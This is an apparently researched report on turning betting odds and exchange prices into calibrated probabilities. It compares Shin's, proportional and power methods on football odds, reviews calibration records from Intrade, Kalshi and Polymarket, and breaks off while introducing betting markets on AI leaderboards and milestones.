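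Locked-up money can also raise the booksum on an exchange that has no bookmaker. Suppose the four companies' contracts settle in three years and traders must put up the full cost of each one. Buying No on all four costs $4 minus the sum of the Yes prices, and it pays $3, because three of the companies will not finish first. At 4% interest, that $3 is worth $2.67 today, so the trade is profitable only if the Yes prices add up to more than $1.33. If the exchange requires less money up front because only one company can win, traders can profit from any sum above $1, apart from fees.

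## Accuracy contests between conversion formulas on settled bookmaker odds

Researchers have mostly tested the conversion formulas on sports betting, which has by far the largest collections of settled odds. They convert the odds on past matches with each formula and score the probabilities against the results. Every match has one undisputed result, and bookmakers price thousands of similar matches each season, so these tests can detect differences too small to see in a few hundred bets. But football odds usually settle within days, one season is much like the next, and professionals set the prices. A formula that does well under these conditions could still do badly on prices that amateurs set a year ahead for something that has never happened before.

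### Shin's method against the proportional method

*On determining probability forecasts from betting odds* (Štrumbelj, 2014) compares Shin's method with the proportional method and with regression models fitted to the odds and results of past matches. *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* (Egidi, Pauli and Torelli, 2018) reports that Shin's method gave the best results overall, and cites three other studies in which it improved on the proportional method.

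Štrumbelj used the ranked probability score, which treats a home win, a draw and an away win as ordered outcomes. It averages two squared errors, one in the probability of a home win and one in the probability of a home win or a draw. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% for the home team, 25% for a draw and 15% for the away team scores 0.19 if the match ends in a draw and 0.54 if the away team wins.

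Clarke, Kovalchik and Ingram (2017) compared the four most popular conversions on tennis, horse-racing and greyhound odds. Koning and Zijm (2022), in *Betting market efficiency and prediction in binary choice models*, report that Clarke et al. also found Shin's method more accurate than the proportional one. For tennis, the additive method is exactly as accurate as Shin's, because the two give identical probabilities when there are only two players. Candila and Scognamillo, in *Estimating the implied probabilities in the tennis betting market*, proposed a new formula that forecast better than the existing ones, but the comparison was in-sample, which tends to overstate a new method's accuracy.

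Koning and Zijm tested calibration directly instead of computing a score. They took Bet365's odds on home wins over 18 seasons of the English Premier League and Spain's La Liga, with 6,840 matches in each league, and converted them to probabilities by both methods. They estimated the intercept and slope of the recalibration formula, which would be 0 and 1 for calibrated probabilities. The p-value in the table is the chance of getting estimates at least as far from 0 and 1 as theirs if the probabilities were calibrated.

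| League and method | Intercept | Slope | p-value | Corrected value of an 80% quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premier League, proportional | 0.068 | 1.021 | 0.050 | 82% |
| Premier League, Shin | 0.038 | 0.975 | 0.219 | 80% |
| La Liga, proportional | 0.115 | 1.094 | below 0.001 | 84% |
| La Liga, Shin | 0.074 | 1.028 | 0.038 | 82% |

Koning and Zijm chose a threshold of 1%, and only the proportional probabilities for La Liga failed it. When they allowed the calibration curve to bend, both methods failed in La Liga. Strong home favourites won more often than either method implied, while the probabilities for longshots were about right.

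The Premier League result is closer than their conclusion suggests. They call the proportional probabilities biased there because of a test that also included the home team's recent form and whether the match fell on a weekend. That test gave a p-value of 0.007 for the proportional method and 0.035 for Shin's, although the two added variables had no significant effect. At the more common 5% threshold, Shin's probabilities would have been judged biased too.

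### Five bookmakers and 90,014 matches

In a much larger contest, Goto and colleagues computed the mean log loss of each odds-only method, using home, draw and away odds from five bookmakers on 90,014 football matches between 2012 and 2024.

| Bookmaker | Proportional | Shin | Shin, closed form | Power | Equal standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet365 | 1.00372 | 1.00336 | 1.00362 | 1.00334 | 1.00341 |
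| Bet&Win | 1.00417 | 1.00356 | 1.00368 | 1.00350 | 1.00349 |
| Interwetten | 1.00575 | 1.00477 | 1.00479 | 1.00455 | 1.00449 |
| Pinnacle | 1.00449 | 1.00432 | 1.00430 | 1.00431 | 1.00428 |
| William Hill | 1.00425 | 1.00360 | 1.00404 | 1.00349 | 1.00359 |

The proportional method was the least accurate at all five bookmakers. Goto and colleagues' formula, which subtracts an equal number of standard errors from each quote, was the most accurate at Bet&Win, Interwetten and Pinnacle. The power method was the most accurate at the other two, and its lead over their formula was statistically significant at both. Shin's method also beat their formula significantly at Bet365. The formula's derivation is shaky, but its record on football is as good as that of any other method that uses only the odds.

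Kizildemir, Akin and Alkan (2025) give a closed-form version of Shin's method that avoids the computer search for the insider share. As Goto and colleagues apply it, this version treats each outcome as a two-way bet against all the others combined, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Shin's method and the additive method give the same probabilities for two-way bets, so this amounts to subtracting half the margin from every quote before rescaling. With three outcomes, that lowers longshots more than Shin's original method does. The closed-form version had a higher log loss than the original at every bookmaker except Pinnacle.

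Goto also used the equal-standard-errors formula in an annual contest to forecast American college basketball tournaments, where entrants submit their probabilities before the first game. His entries finished in the top 10% in five of nine competitions. The entries also involved other data processing, and he didn't enter the same forecasts with another conversion formula, so we can't tell from the results how much the formula helped.

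### How much the choice matters

At Bet365, switching from the proportional to the power method lowered the log loss by 0.00038, which raised the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual results from 36.65% to 36.67%. Giving each of the three possible results a probability of one third would produce a log loss of 1.0986. The proportional method improves on that by 0.0949, and the power method increases this improvement by only 0.4%. The choice of formula made the most difference at Interwetten, where the best one increased the improvement by 1.4%.

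Detecting gaps this small takes thousands of matches. If the better of two formulas gives the true probabilities and has an average log-loss advantage of d, its advantage in a single match has a variance of about 2d. The average over N matches then has a standard error of about √(2d/N), so N must be about 8/d for d to be twice its standard error. That is about 21,000 matches for the Bet365 gap and 6,300 for the Interwetten gap.

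Matter of Stats' *Removing Vig from Bookmaker Prices* (2024) seems to contradict the other results. It compared several conversions on 2,375 Australian football games and chose the proportional method ("vig" is bettors' slang for the margin). The method's probabilities were well calibrated at every level, and it performed well even in games with very short or very long odds on the home team. But by the calculation above, a sample of 2,375 games can reliably reveal only gaps of about 0.0034 or more, nearly three times the largest gap in the five-bookmaker table. The Australian odds may have no favourite–longshot bias, or the sample may be too small to detect it. The time of the quote made a clearer difference, with closing prices giving better probabilities than opening prices.

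Averages over all matches also hide where the formulas disagree. The table below shows the converted odds for two invented matches with margins just above 0.05.

| Result | Decimal odds | Proportional | Shin | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even match: home win | 2.50 | 37.8% | 38.0% | 38.1% |
| Even match: draw | 3.40 | 27.8% | 27.6% | 27.5% |
| Even match: away win | 2.75 | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
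| One-sided match: home win | 1.20 | 79.1% | 80.9% | 82.0% |
| One-sided match: draw | 7.00 | 13.6% | 12.8% | 12.0% |
| One-sided match: away win | 13.00 | 7.3% | 6.3% | 6.1% |

In the even match, no two estimates of the same result differ by more than about 0.3 percentage points. In the one-sided match, the proportional method gives an away win 1.2 times the probability that the power method does. If the power probabilities were true, using the proportional ones would raise the expected log loss by 0.00002 in the even match and by 0.0026 in the one-sided match, about a hundred times as much. An analyst who only wants the chance of an outcome quoted near 40% can therefore use any of these formulas. For an outcome quoted below about 10%, the choice of formula can change the estimate by a fifth or more, and an average score over mostly balanced matches is weak evidence of which estimate is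 right.

Differences of this size can also change the conclusions of research that uses the probabilities. Sports economists use betting odds to measure how evenly matched two teams are, often to study whether close contests draw larger crowds. Štrumbelj (2016), in *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds*, found that the proportional method, Shin's method and regression models could lead to contradictory conclusions about this.

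### One exponent estimated from past results

Goto and colleagues also tested their fitted version of the power method. It raises each inverse odds to a power b and divides by the total:

pᵢ = rᵢ^b / (r₁^b + r₂^b + … + rₙ^b)

The exponent b is the same for every match and was chosen to give the lowest log loss on past results. With b = 1, the formula is the proportional method. A value above 1 moves probability from longshots to favourites, so b measures the strength of the favourite–longshot bias. For two outcomes, b is the slope of the recalibration formula with the intercept set to zero.

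Unlike the odds-only methods, this model doesn't estimate the bias from the margin. Its probabilities stay the same if the margin grows but the relative odds don't change, and the model can correct odds whose implied probabilities already sum to 1.

The fitted exponents were 1.06 for Pinnacle, 1.08 for Bet365, 1.12 for both Bet&Win and William Hill, and 1.15 for Interwetten. The best odds-only formula improved most on the proportional method at the bookmakers with the largest exponents. The improvement was 0.00021 at Pinnacle, about 0.0007 at both Bet&Win and William Hill, and 0.00126 at Interwetten.

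The inverse odds, raised to the power fitted to past results, summed on average to between 0.95 and 0.98 before rescaling to 1. The ordinary power method uses the exponent that makes the sum exactly 1, so on average it shifts less probability towards favourites than the fitted power does. The margin was therefore an imperfect guide to the bias, even among professional bookmakers.

For the invented book on four AI companies, the proportional method gives company A 55.6% and company D 5.6%. An exponent of 1.06 gives them 57.2% and 5.0%, and an exponent of 1.15 gives them 59.6% and 4.2%. These exponents come from European football odds, so they only illustrate how large the correction might be.

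It would be useful to know whether fitting the exponent beats the odds-only formulas, but the published scores can't settle that.

| Bookmaker | Fitted exponent | Log loss of fitted model | Log loss of proportional method | Lowest log loss of an odds-only method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet365 | 1.08 | 1.00375 | 1.00372 | 1.00334 |
| Bet&Win | 1.12 | 1.00404 | 1.00417 | 1.00349 |
| Interwetten | 1.15 | 1.00333 | 1.00575 | 1.00449 |
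| Pinnacle | 1.06 | 1.00306 | 1.00449 | 1.00428 |
| William Hill | 1.12 | 1.00239 | 1.00425 | 1.00349 |

The fitted model appears to win at three bookmakers and lose at two. However, Goto and colleagues don't say that they scored both groups of methods on the same matches, and the Bet365 figures suggest that they didn't. The proportional method is the fitted model with the exponent b set to 1, so choosing the best b for a set of matches can't give a higher log loss on those matches than the proportional method does. Yet the fitted model's reported log loss at Bet365 is higher. Perhaps they fitted b on some matches and scored the model on others. If so, the gaps in the table partly reflect which matches were easier to predict, and they are small enough that this could explain them entirely.

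Comparisons within the fitted group are safer. Goto and colleagues also fitted multinomial and ordered logistic regression, two standard models with more parameters. Both did worse than the single exponent at every bookmaker, by 0.002 to 0.004, which is more than any gap between the odds-only formulas. Their explanation is that the larger models are designed to capture relationships that the odds already take into account. The form of the inputs may matter as much. The larger models use decimal odds, and no choice of parameters would make them reproduce even the proportional probabilities, whereas the single-exponent model starts from those probabilities and only adjusts them. Štrumbelj's earlier finding that regression models did worse than Shin's method also suggests that fitting to past results does not guarantee accuracy.

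### Too few draws

Goto and colleagues compared the sum of each method's draw probabilities with the number of drawn matches. The proportional method's total did not differ significantly from the actual number at any bookmaker. The methods that lower longshots' probabilities tended to give too few draws. All four fell significantly short at Bet365, and all but Shin's original method did at Bet&Win and Interwetten. At Pinnacle and William Hill, only the closed-form version of Shin's method did, which fits its heavier reduction of unlikely outcomes. The fitted exponent also gave significantly too few draws at every bookmaker except Pinnacle.

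Bookmakers rarely make a draw the most likely result, so a formula that moves probability from unlikely to likely results usually takes some from the draw. In the invented matches above, the power method lowers the draw's probability from 27.8% to 27.5% and from 13.6% to 12.0%. Egidi and colleagues found that Shin's method also tended to give lower draw probabilities than the proportional method in ten seasons of La Liga odds from seven bookmakers. This reduction may be wrong, because draws don't seem to be overpriced as much as other unlikely results. Koning and Zijm cite a 2007 study of English football by Deschamps and Gergaud that found the usual bias in odds on home and away wins and the reverse in odds on draws.

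Even a small shortfall can be statistically significant. If a quarter of the 90,014 matches ended in a draw, the expected count would be about 22,500, with a standard deviation of about 150 under the Poisson test that Goto and colleagues used. A shortfall of 300 draws would then be significant, though it is only a third of a percentage point per match. The power method could therefore misjudge draws and still have a lower log loss than the proportional method, because it gained more on home and away wins than it lost on draws.

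The two logistic models predicted about the right number of draws. This is largely expected of the multinomial model, because its separate constant for draws makes it match the number of draws in the data used to fit it. Goto and colleagues suggest giving their model a second exponent for draws but haven't tested this.

The draw result is a problem for every formula that uses only the size of a quote. Two outcomes with the same odds can have different biases because bettors treat them differently. In the four-company book, for example, bettors might overrate a famous company whatever its odds, and no single exponent would correct that. Štrumbelj's 2016 paper offers some reassurance on this point for football, with evidence against an earlier claim that bookmakers' odds favour better-supported teams.

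### Margin and accuracy

Goto and colleagues inferred from Shin's model that odds with small margins should be less accurate. To test this, they correlated each bookmaker's average booksum in a season with the log loss of its odds in that season. The correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.11 depending on the conversion method, with p-values between 0.41 and 0.62. A positive correlation means larger margins went with less accurate odds, the opposite of what they expected, but correlations this weak could easily be chance.

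The test had low statistical power. Although it drew on 90,014 matches, the p-values correspond to only about 60 bookmaker-season pairs, and with that many, a correlation would have to reach about 0.25 to be significant. The pairs also aren't independent, because a season in which many favourites win lowers the log loss of all five bookmakers. The result gives no reason to prefer odds with a large or small margin, and it can't rule out a modest correlation in either direction.

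The type of bet may be a better guide. In *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds*, Hegarty and Whelan (2025) found a favourite–longshot bias in bookmakers' win-draw-loss odds, but not in the same bookmakers' handicap odds, which give the weaker team a head start in goals, on the same matches. Correcting handicap odds with an exponent estimated from the same bookmaker's win-draw-loss odds would therefore introduce a bias.

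## Calibration records of Kalshi, Polymarket and earlier exchanges

The Yes and No prices of an exchange trade already sum to $1, so researchers can tell whether they are miscalibrated only by checking records of settled contracts. The largest records now cover hundreds of millions of trades. Most show a favourite–longshot bias, but its size and sometimes its direction depend on the subject, the time left until settlement and how researchers weight the trades.

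### Intrade: accurate near the close, biased months ahead

*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) studied 512,612 transactions in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an exchange that has since closed. The markets opened between 2002 and 2007, and most ran for months. Some markets had linked outcomes, such as those on two candidates for the same Senate seat, so Page and Clemen grouped the markets into 597 competitions. They drew ten transactions at random from each competition, which kept the US presidential election, with its tens of thousands of transactions, from dominating the results.

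Contracts trading at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those at 80 cents paid out 87.4%. In politics, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. On the log-odds scale, the slope between the two points is about 1.3 for all markets and 1.7 for politics.

Prices were close to the observed frequencies shortly before expiry and furthest from them more than 100 days ahead. Page and Clemen also fitted a curve that gives the price as a function of the true probability. This is the recalibration formula in reverse, so the curve's exponent is 1/b. For markets outside sports and politics, the exponent was 0.98 at expiry (a slope b of 1.02) and about 0.001 lower for every day left. For political markets it was a further 0.33 lower, which implies a slope of about 1.5 at expiry and about 1.8 with 100 days left. Political prices may therefore have been too close to 50% even at expiry.

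Page and Clemen attribute the effect of the time horizon to the cost of tying up money. Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000, but the bias persisted.

They also checked whether the bias was stable enough to use. They estimated a calibration curve from the older half of the markets and used it to set trading rules for the newer half. A rule that followed the whole curve, including a small stretch between 8 and 10 cents where contracts appeared underpriced, earned 5.25%. A simpler rule of buying above 50 cents and selling below earned 9.55%. The bias had carried over to new markets but the finer details of the curve had not, which is a reason to prefer a correction with few parameters. Neither profit was large for money locked up for months. A trader who discounted future money at 25% a year would have gained nothing from either rule.

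### Kalshi: how a small error becomes a large loss

Bürgi and colleagues collected 46,282 Kalshi contracts from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. Each had been open for at least 24 hours and had attracted at least $1,000. They recorded the last price before closing and, where possible, the price at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. Every trade has a buyer of Yes and a buyer of No, so each recorded price gave two purchase prices, for a total of 313,972. About two-thirds were 10 cents or less, or 90 cents or more.

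Buyers of contracts costing up to 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. The errors in probability were small, but a small error causes a large percentage loss when the price is low. Like the longshot at odds of 20 in the first section, a contract that costs 5 cents and wins 3% of the time loses its buyers 40% of their money, although its price is off by only two percentage points. People on the other side pay 95 cents for a contract that wins 97% of the time, so they earn 2.1%. At a price of 50 cents, a two-point error would cost buyers 4%.

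The example also explains how the average contract in the study could return −20% even though traders on Kalshi, before fees, only pay one another and so make zero total profit. Averaging returns over contracts gives the 40% loss on the 5-cent contract the same weight as the 2.1% gain on the 95-cent contract. The average is −19%, although the two buyers together staked $1 and received $1.

A regression on the Yes contracts gives a better idea of how far the prices were off. Measured in cents, the average profit before fees was

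−1.74 + 0.034 × price

A contract at 5 cents therefore won about 3.4% of the time, one at 20 cents about 18.9%, and one at 80 cents about 81.0%. The straight line can't be right everywhere, because it gives a negative probability at 1 cent. For prices between 20 and 80 cents, it implies a correction of about one percentage point or less, far smaller than the correction for Intrade.

The average gap between price and outcome shrank as closing approached, but the bias did not. The coefficient on price was 0.038 ten days before closing and 0.036 at the last trade, with no clear trend in between. The Intrade sample was too small to detect errors of one or two points, so the apparent contradiction with its result may not be real. Even 600 independent contracts at 20 cents would leave a standard error of 1.6 points.

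The bias was weaker in the first four months of 2025, when the coefficient on price was 0.021, down from 0.048 in 2024. But the constant term hardly changed, and according to the fitted lines, a Yes contract at 5 cents was 1.7 cents too expensive in 2025, compared with 1.6 cents in 2024. The overpricing of cheap No contracts nearly disappeared, falling from 2.8 cents to 0.1. The 2025 prices look more like a shift than compression, with Yes slightly too expensive at almost every price. Four months of data can't establish that, and the mix of contracts changed when Kalshi began taking sports bets in January 2025.

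### Makers and takers

Kalshi calls the person who posts an offer the maker and the person who accepts it the taker. Its records identify both for every trade. Bürgi and colleagues found that takers lost 31.5% on the average contract and makers lost 9.6%.

Makers wait for a better price, and during the study period only takers paid fees. Takers also bought more of the contracts with the worst returns. They made 56.5% of the purchases at 10 cents or less, while makers made the same share of purchases at 90 cents or more. Makers earned 2.6% on contracts costing 50 cents or more but lost money on cheap ones, so the bias isn't just what takers pay to trade immediately.

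A probability read from the last traded price depends on which side the taker bought. The price is at the upper end of the spread if the taker bought Yes and at the lower end if the taker bought No. For the inflation contract in the first section, those prices would be 32 and 28 cents. A correction fitted to last trades averages over both cases, so it will be slightly wrong for each. Fitting it to midpoints avoids this, but requires a record of the offers as well as the trades.

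### Slopes by subject and horizon

Le fitted the recalibration formula separately for each subject and horizon, using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. The fits exclude prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, where a one-cent change is a large step on the log-odds scale. The table shows some of the slopes for Kalshi.

| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours | 2 days to 1 week | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month |
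|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Political prices were too close to 50% at nearly every horizon. Sports prices needed almost no correction in the last week but were much too close to 50% more than a month ahead. Weather prices in the last hour were too far from 50%. If the intercepts were zero, a price of 70 cents would correspond to a probability of 83% for a political contract a few days before closing, 81% for a sports contract more than a month ahead, and 64% for a weather contract in its last hour.

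The ranking of categories does not depend on the formula. Expected calibration error, the average gap between price and the observed frequency of the outcome, was 11.7 percentage points in politics, 2.2 in entertainment, 1.6 in finance and weather, and less than 1 in sports and cryptocurrency.

Slopes tend to rise with the horizon, as they did on Intrade, but part of the rise may come from comparing different contracts. Many weather and cryptocurrency contracts exist for only a day or an hour, so the ones trading a month ahead are unusual. Le therefore repeated the analysis on 2,859 contracts that had traded in all of four broad periods. Political slopes were 1.34 in the last day, 1.24 from a day to a week, 1.34 from a week to a month, and 1.63 beyond that. Sports slopes rose from 0.89 to 1.37. The pattern held in both categories, though the slopes were smaller than in the first analysis.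 Too few long-lived weather and cryptocurrency contracts remained to show a reliable pattern.

Slopes also vary widely within a subject. In politics, they ranged from 1.53 to 2.87 for contracts on the US Electoral College, depending on the horizon, and from 0.54 to 1.64 for contracts on the actions of the Trump administration. Mixing different groups of contracts explains why the overall political slope drops to 0.93 between one and three hours before closing, which would otherwise suggest slight overconfidence. At that horizon, contracts on the Trump administration made up 63% of the trades and had a slope of 1.08, Electoral College contracts had a slope of 1.81, and a small group of contracts on the outgoing Biden administration had a slope below zero.

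As on Kalshi, political prices on Polymarket were the most compressed, with an average slope of 1.45, against 1.06 for both sports and cryptocurrency. But at the longest horizon, more than a month ahead, the political slope was only 1.08 on Polymarket, compared with 1.73 on Kalshi, and the sports slope was 1.34, compared with 1.74. The evidence that long-horizon prices need a large correction is therefore weaker than the Kalshi table suggests.

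### Correcting a price of 70 cents

For the 70-cent political contract in the first section, the slope of 1.83 for two days to a week before closing raises the log-odds from 0.847 to 1.551, which is a probability of about 83%.

This calculation leaves out the intercept. Across Le's political fits, which also separate trades by size, the intercept averaged only −0.006 because positive and negative values cancel. The average absolute value was 0.208, which would put the corrected probability at 79% or 85%, depending on the sign. The largest was 0.495, which would give 74% or 89%. In cryptocurrency, the largest was 1.667, which would turn a price of 50 cents into 84% or 16%, though such extreme values came from thinly traded groups of contracts.

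Another reason to keep the intercept is that logistic regression fits it together with the slope, so the fitted slope is best only when used with that intercept. A correction without an intercept requires refitting the slope with the intercept fixed at zero.

The slope of 1.83 is also at the high end of the plausible values. Le estimated it by weighting each trade by the number of contracts bought. When he weighted all trades equally, the political slope at this horizon was 0.54 lower, or about 1.29, which corrects the 70-cent price to 75%. The slope of 1.24, from the contracts that traded in all four periods, corrects it to 74%. The correction is upward in every version, but its size ranges from 4 to 13 percentage points.

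The weighting matters because prices were more compressed in large political trades on Kalshi than in small ones, although people who bet more might be expected to be better informed. The slope was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. Sports trades showed no such gap. On Polymarket, the political gap was smaller and could have been due to chance.

### Polymarket: three returns from the same purchases

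In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) examined 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. They compared the price of each purchase with the contract's final payout, whether or not the buyer had sold it before then. They classed purchases below 10 cents as longshots and those at 90 cents or more as favourites.

Longshots returned −6.3%, −19.3% or +4.1%, depending on how the purchases were combined. Favourites returned between +0.3% and +0.8% in all three calculations.

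The differences arise because Polymarket groups related contracts into events. "Who will win the election?" is an event, with a separate contract for each candidate. Suppose event X has one contract, on which longshot buyers earn 50%, and event Y has nine, on each of which they lose 20%. The average return is −13% over the ten contracts and +15% over the two events. If buyers spent $50 on X and $950 on Y, they lost $165 of their $1,000, a return of −16.5%. All three returns are correct, but they differ in whether each contract, each event or each dollar counts equally.

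Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe moved from one average to another by changing one set of weights at a time.

| Step | What counts equally | Longshot return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every contract | −6.30% |
| 2 | Every event, and every contract within an event | +4.03% |
| 3 | Every event, and every dollar within an event | +4.09% |
| 4 | Every dollar | −19.35% |

Step 2 reduces the influence of events with many contracts. The return rises by 10.3 percentage points, so longshots in those events must have done worse than average. Step 3 changes the weights only within each event, and the return barely moves. Step 4 weights each event by how much buyers spent on its longshots. The return falls by 23.4 points because buyers spent the most in events where longshots did badly.

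The average event with a single contract returned −2.3% on longshots, while events with two to five contracts returned +47% and those with more than 25 returned −12%, so larger events are not always worse for longshots. Single-contract events make up 80% of all events with longshot purchases, and events with two to five contracts make up only 9%. Without the latter, the positive average at step 3 would be about −0.4%. Many sports events have two to five contracts, and Polymarket's longshots did well in sports.

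These averages are also sensitive to a few wins and to the choice of sample. The average longshot cost 1.17 cents, so a winning one paid about 85 times its price, and a few wins can change the result for a whole category. The 95% confidence interval for the return per dollar runs from −47% to +8%. Including only markets that were due to close at least 90 days before the data end changes the average return per contract from negative to +31%. Raising the cutoff from 10 cents to 20 makes all three averages negative, at −14.9% per contract, −4.9% per event and −8.9% per dollar, so their disagreement comes mostly from the cheapest contracts.

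The disagreement hardly matters to someone who wants a probability, because the average gap between frequency and price below 10 cents was only −0.23 percentage points when each contract bought counted equally and +0.24 when each listed contract did. The average return can be negative even when the average gap is positive, because dividing by the price magnifies errors on the cheapest contracts. Studies of longshot returns examine the prices at which bettors lose the largest share of their money, but the largest gaps, which need the largest corrections, were in the middle of the price range. Contracts between 35 and 40 cents won 5.9 points less often than their prices implied, and contracts between 60 and 65 cents won 7.3 points more often. A slope of about 1.6 would produce errors of roughly that size.

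The bias also varied by subject.

| Subject | Longshot return, every contract equal | Longshot return, every dollar equal |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16% | −46% |
| Cryptocurrency | −15% | −13% |
| Culture | −26% | −19% |
| Finance | −3% | −72% |
| Weather | −25% | +25% |
| Sports | +2% | +18% |

In politics and cryptocurrency, longshots lost money and favourites made money under both weightings, and the intervals for all of these returns exclude zero. Culture and Tech showed the same pattern, though the losses per dollar on their longshots could be due to chance. Sports did not show the usual bias. Longshots there made money on average, though the gain was within a wide margin of error, and favourites lost 0.2% when every contract counted equally.

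As on Kalshi, buyers of longshots did worse when they accepted an offer than when they posted one. If every contract counts equally, buyers who accepted offers lost 31.2% and those who posted them lost 3.5%. Per dollar, the losses were 22.2% and 17.6%, which narrows the gap from 27.7 percentage points to 4.6.

### Favourites in the last hours of temperature markets

The usual bias can also reverse. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied bets on the daily high temperature in ten cities, including London, Seoul and New York. Each event usually offers 7 to 11 temperature ranges, and exactly one wins. Their data cover 2,189 events between December 2025 and July 2026. They measured the bias in the 1,585 events before June and kept July's for testing.

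Two days before the daily peak, contracts below 10 cents were too expensive by about 0.9 percentage points. That error faded, and the contracts became slightly too cheap between nine and three hours before the peak. Over the same period, a much larger error appeared in high-priced contracts. Six hours before the peak, contracts between 75 and 95 cents won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. Traders seem to have become too sure of the most likely range once most of the others had been ruled out.

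Buying No against those favourites in July would have returned 51% after fees, even though only 21% of the bets won. These No contracts were cheap, whereas on Kalshi as a whole, buyers of cheap contracts lost most of their money. The calculation covers only 184 trades and ignores the spread, and the confidence interval for the return runs from 2% to 103%, so it is better evidence that the favourites were overpriced than of how overpriced they were.

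These markets also show why the two-parameter formula can fail within a single subject and horizon. The formula adjusts prices across the whole range, even when the error is confined to one part of it. Suppose contracts at 80 cents win 70% of the time, and all cheaper contracts are calibrated. With the intercept at zero, a slope of 0.61 turns 80% into 70%, but it also raises a correct 5% to 14%. A slope of 0.88 with an intercept of −0.37 fixes both points, but it lowers a correct 30% to 25%.

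Qiu and Qiu therefore fitted a cubic spline, a more flexible curve that can bend differently at low, middle and high prices. On the 310 events in July, it lowered the log loss from 1.4450 to 1.4445. The Brier score and the ranked probability score also improved slightly, but none of the three changes was statistically significant. The bias in the few expensive contracts was large and real, but correcting it hardly changed the scores because they cover every contract in an event, and most were already well priced.

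### What a price of 80 cents has meant

The table below compares the records by how often contracts priced at 20 and 80 cents won, according to each study's frequencies or fitted line. The rows from Le are approximate because they use only the slope.

| Study | Contracts | Won at 20 cents | Won at 80 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page and Clemen | Intrade, all subjects | 15% | 87% |
| Page and Clemen | Intrade, politics | 11% | 93% |
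| Bürgi and colleagues | Kalshi, all subjects, up to 10 days ahead | 19% | 81% |
| Le | Kalshi, politics, 2 days to 1 week ahead | 7% | 93% |
| Le | Polymarket, politics, over 1 month ahead | 18% | 82% |
| Le | Kalshi, sports, 2 days to 1 week ahead | 19% | 81% |
| Le | Kalshi, sports, over 1 month ahead | 8% | 92% |
| Le | Kalshi, weather, last hour | 28% | 72% |

The evidence for correcting prices is most consistent in politics, where it spans two decades. Two studies of three exchanges found that political prices were more compressed than others. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that bets on political longshots on Polymarket lost money under every weighting they used.

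Bürgi and colleagues are the exception. Their fitted line for politics puts a 70-cent Yes contract at just under 70%, while Le's slope gives 83%. Both studies used Kalshi's own records, but they sampled and weighted prices differently. Bürgi and colleagues took one price per contract per day and counted each equally. Most of those prices were near $0 or $1, so prices at the extremes largely determined their line. Le counted every contract traded, which gives larger trades more weight, and excluded prices outside 5 to 95 cents. Weighting Le's trades equally closes more than half of the gap. Le's data also run eight months longer. Both studies may be correct, since Bürgi and colleagues describe the average listed contract and Le describes the average dollar traded. A reader who looks up a single price is closer to the first case, which favours a correction at the smaller end of the range.

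Sports markets don't follow the rule on Polymarket, and on Kalshi they follow it only at long horizons. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) also found that calibration in sports markets changes systematically as settlement approaches. It reports that Kalshi's parlays, which pay only if several results all happen, were priced too high compared with the product of the separate bets' prices, even when the results came from different games and should have been nearly independent. Combined bets therefore need their own correction, in addition to any applied to single contracts.

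In weather markets on both exchanges, the bias reverses in the final hours and favourites become overpriced. Kalshi's slope for three to six hours before closing was 0.73, which converts a price of 80 cents to a probability of 73%. Qiu and Qiu found a similar error on Polymarket six hours before the temperature peak. This overpricing may also help explain why Polymarket's weather longshots lost 25% per contract but gained 25% per dollar, although neither study tested this. Cheap No contracts against an overpriced favourite also count as longshots, and they would have been good purchases.

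Heavy trading did not remove the bias on Intrade, Kalshi or Polymarket. On Intrade, a market's volume made no significant difference to the bias. On Kalshi, the busiest fifth of markets was biased, and so were the other four fifths. On Polymarket, longshots lost most in the contracts with the most previous trading. An analyst therefore can't assume that a heavily traded contract needs no correction.

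Applying one average slope to every exchange price would make some of them less accurate. A slope of 1.3, close to the Intrade average, turns a price of 80 cents into a probability of 86%. Le estimates that Kalshi's political contracts priced at 80 cents a few days before closing won about 93% of the time, so this correction is too small for them. For sports contracts at the same price and horizon, it increases the error from one percentage point to five. For weather contracts at that price in their last hour, it moves the probability in the wrong direction and increases the error from 8 points to 14.

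## Betting markets on AI milestones: what their prices and records show

The right correction for an exchange price depends on what the market is about, and AI is a small category with a short history. On Kalshi and Polymarket, people can bet on which company or model will top a leaderboard, when a company will release a new model, how high models will score, and whether OpenAI will announce artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system about as capable as a person) by a certain year.

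### What traders can bet on

The leaderboard contracts use Arena, a website that ranks AI models by having people compare their responses. Each month, Polymarket traders bet on which company will own the top text model, and Kalshi traders bet on which model it will be. On 24 November 2026, Polymarket's prices gave Google a 97.25% chance of finishing the month first and Anthropic 1.45%, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 models already held the top three places, with six days left in the month.

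Earlier prices have been much less certain. Those in the table below come from The Deep View's *Prediction markets*, DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* and PredictMarketCap. The first three results come from DeFi Rate's list of monthly winners, and *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5* (Miller, 2026) reported the release that decided the other two.

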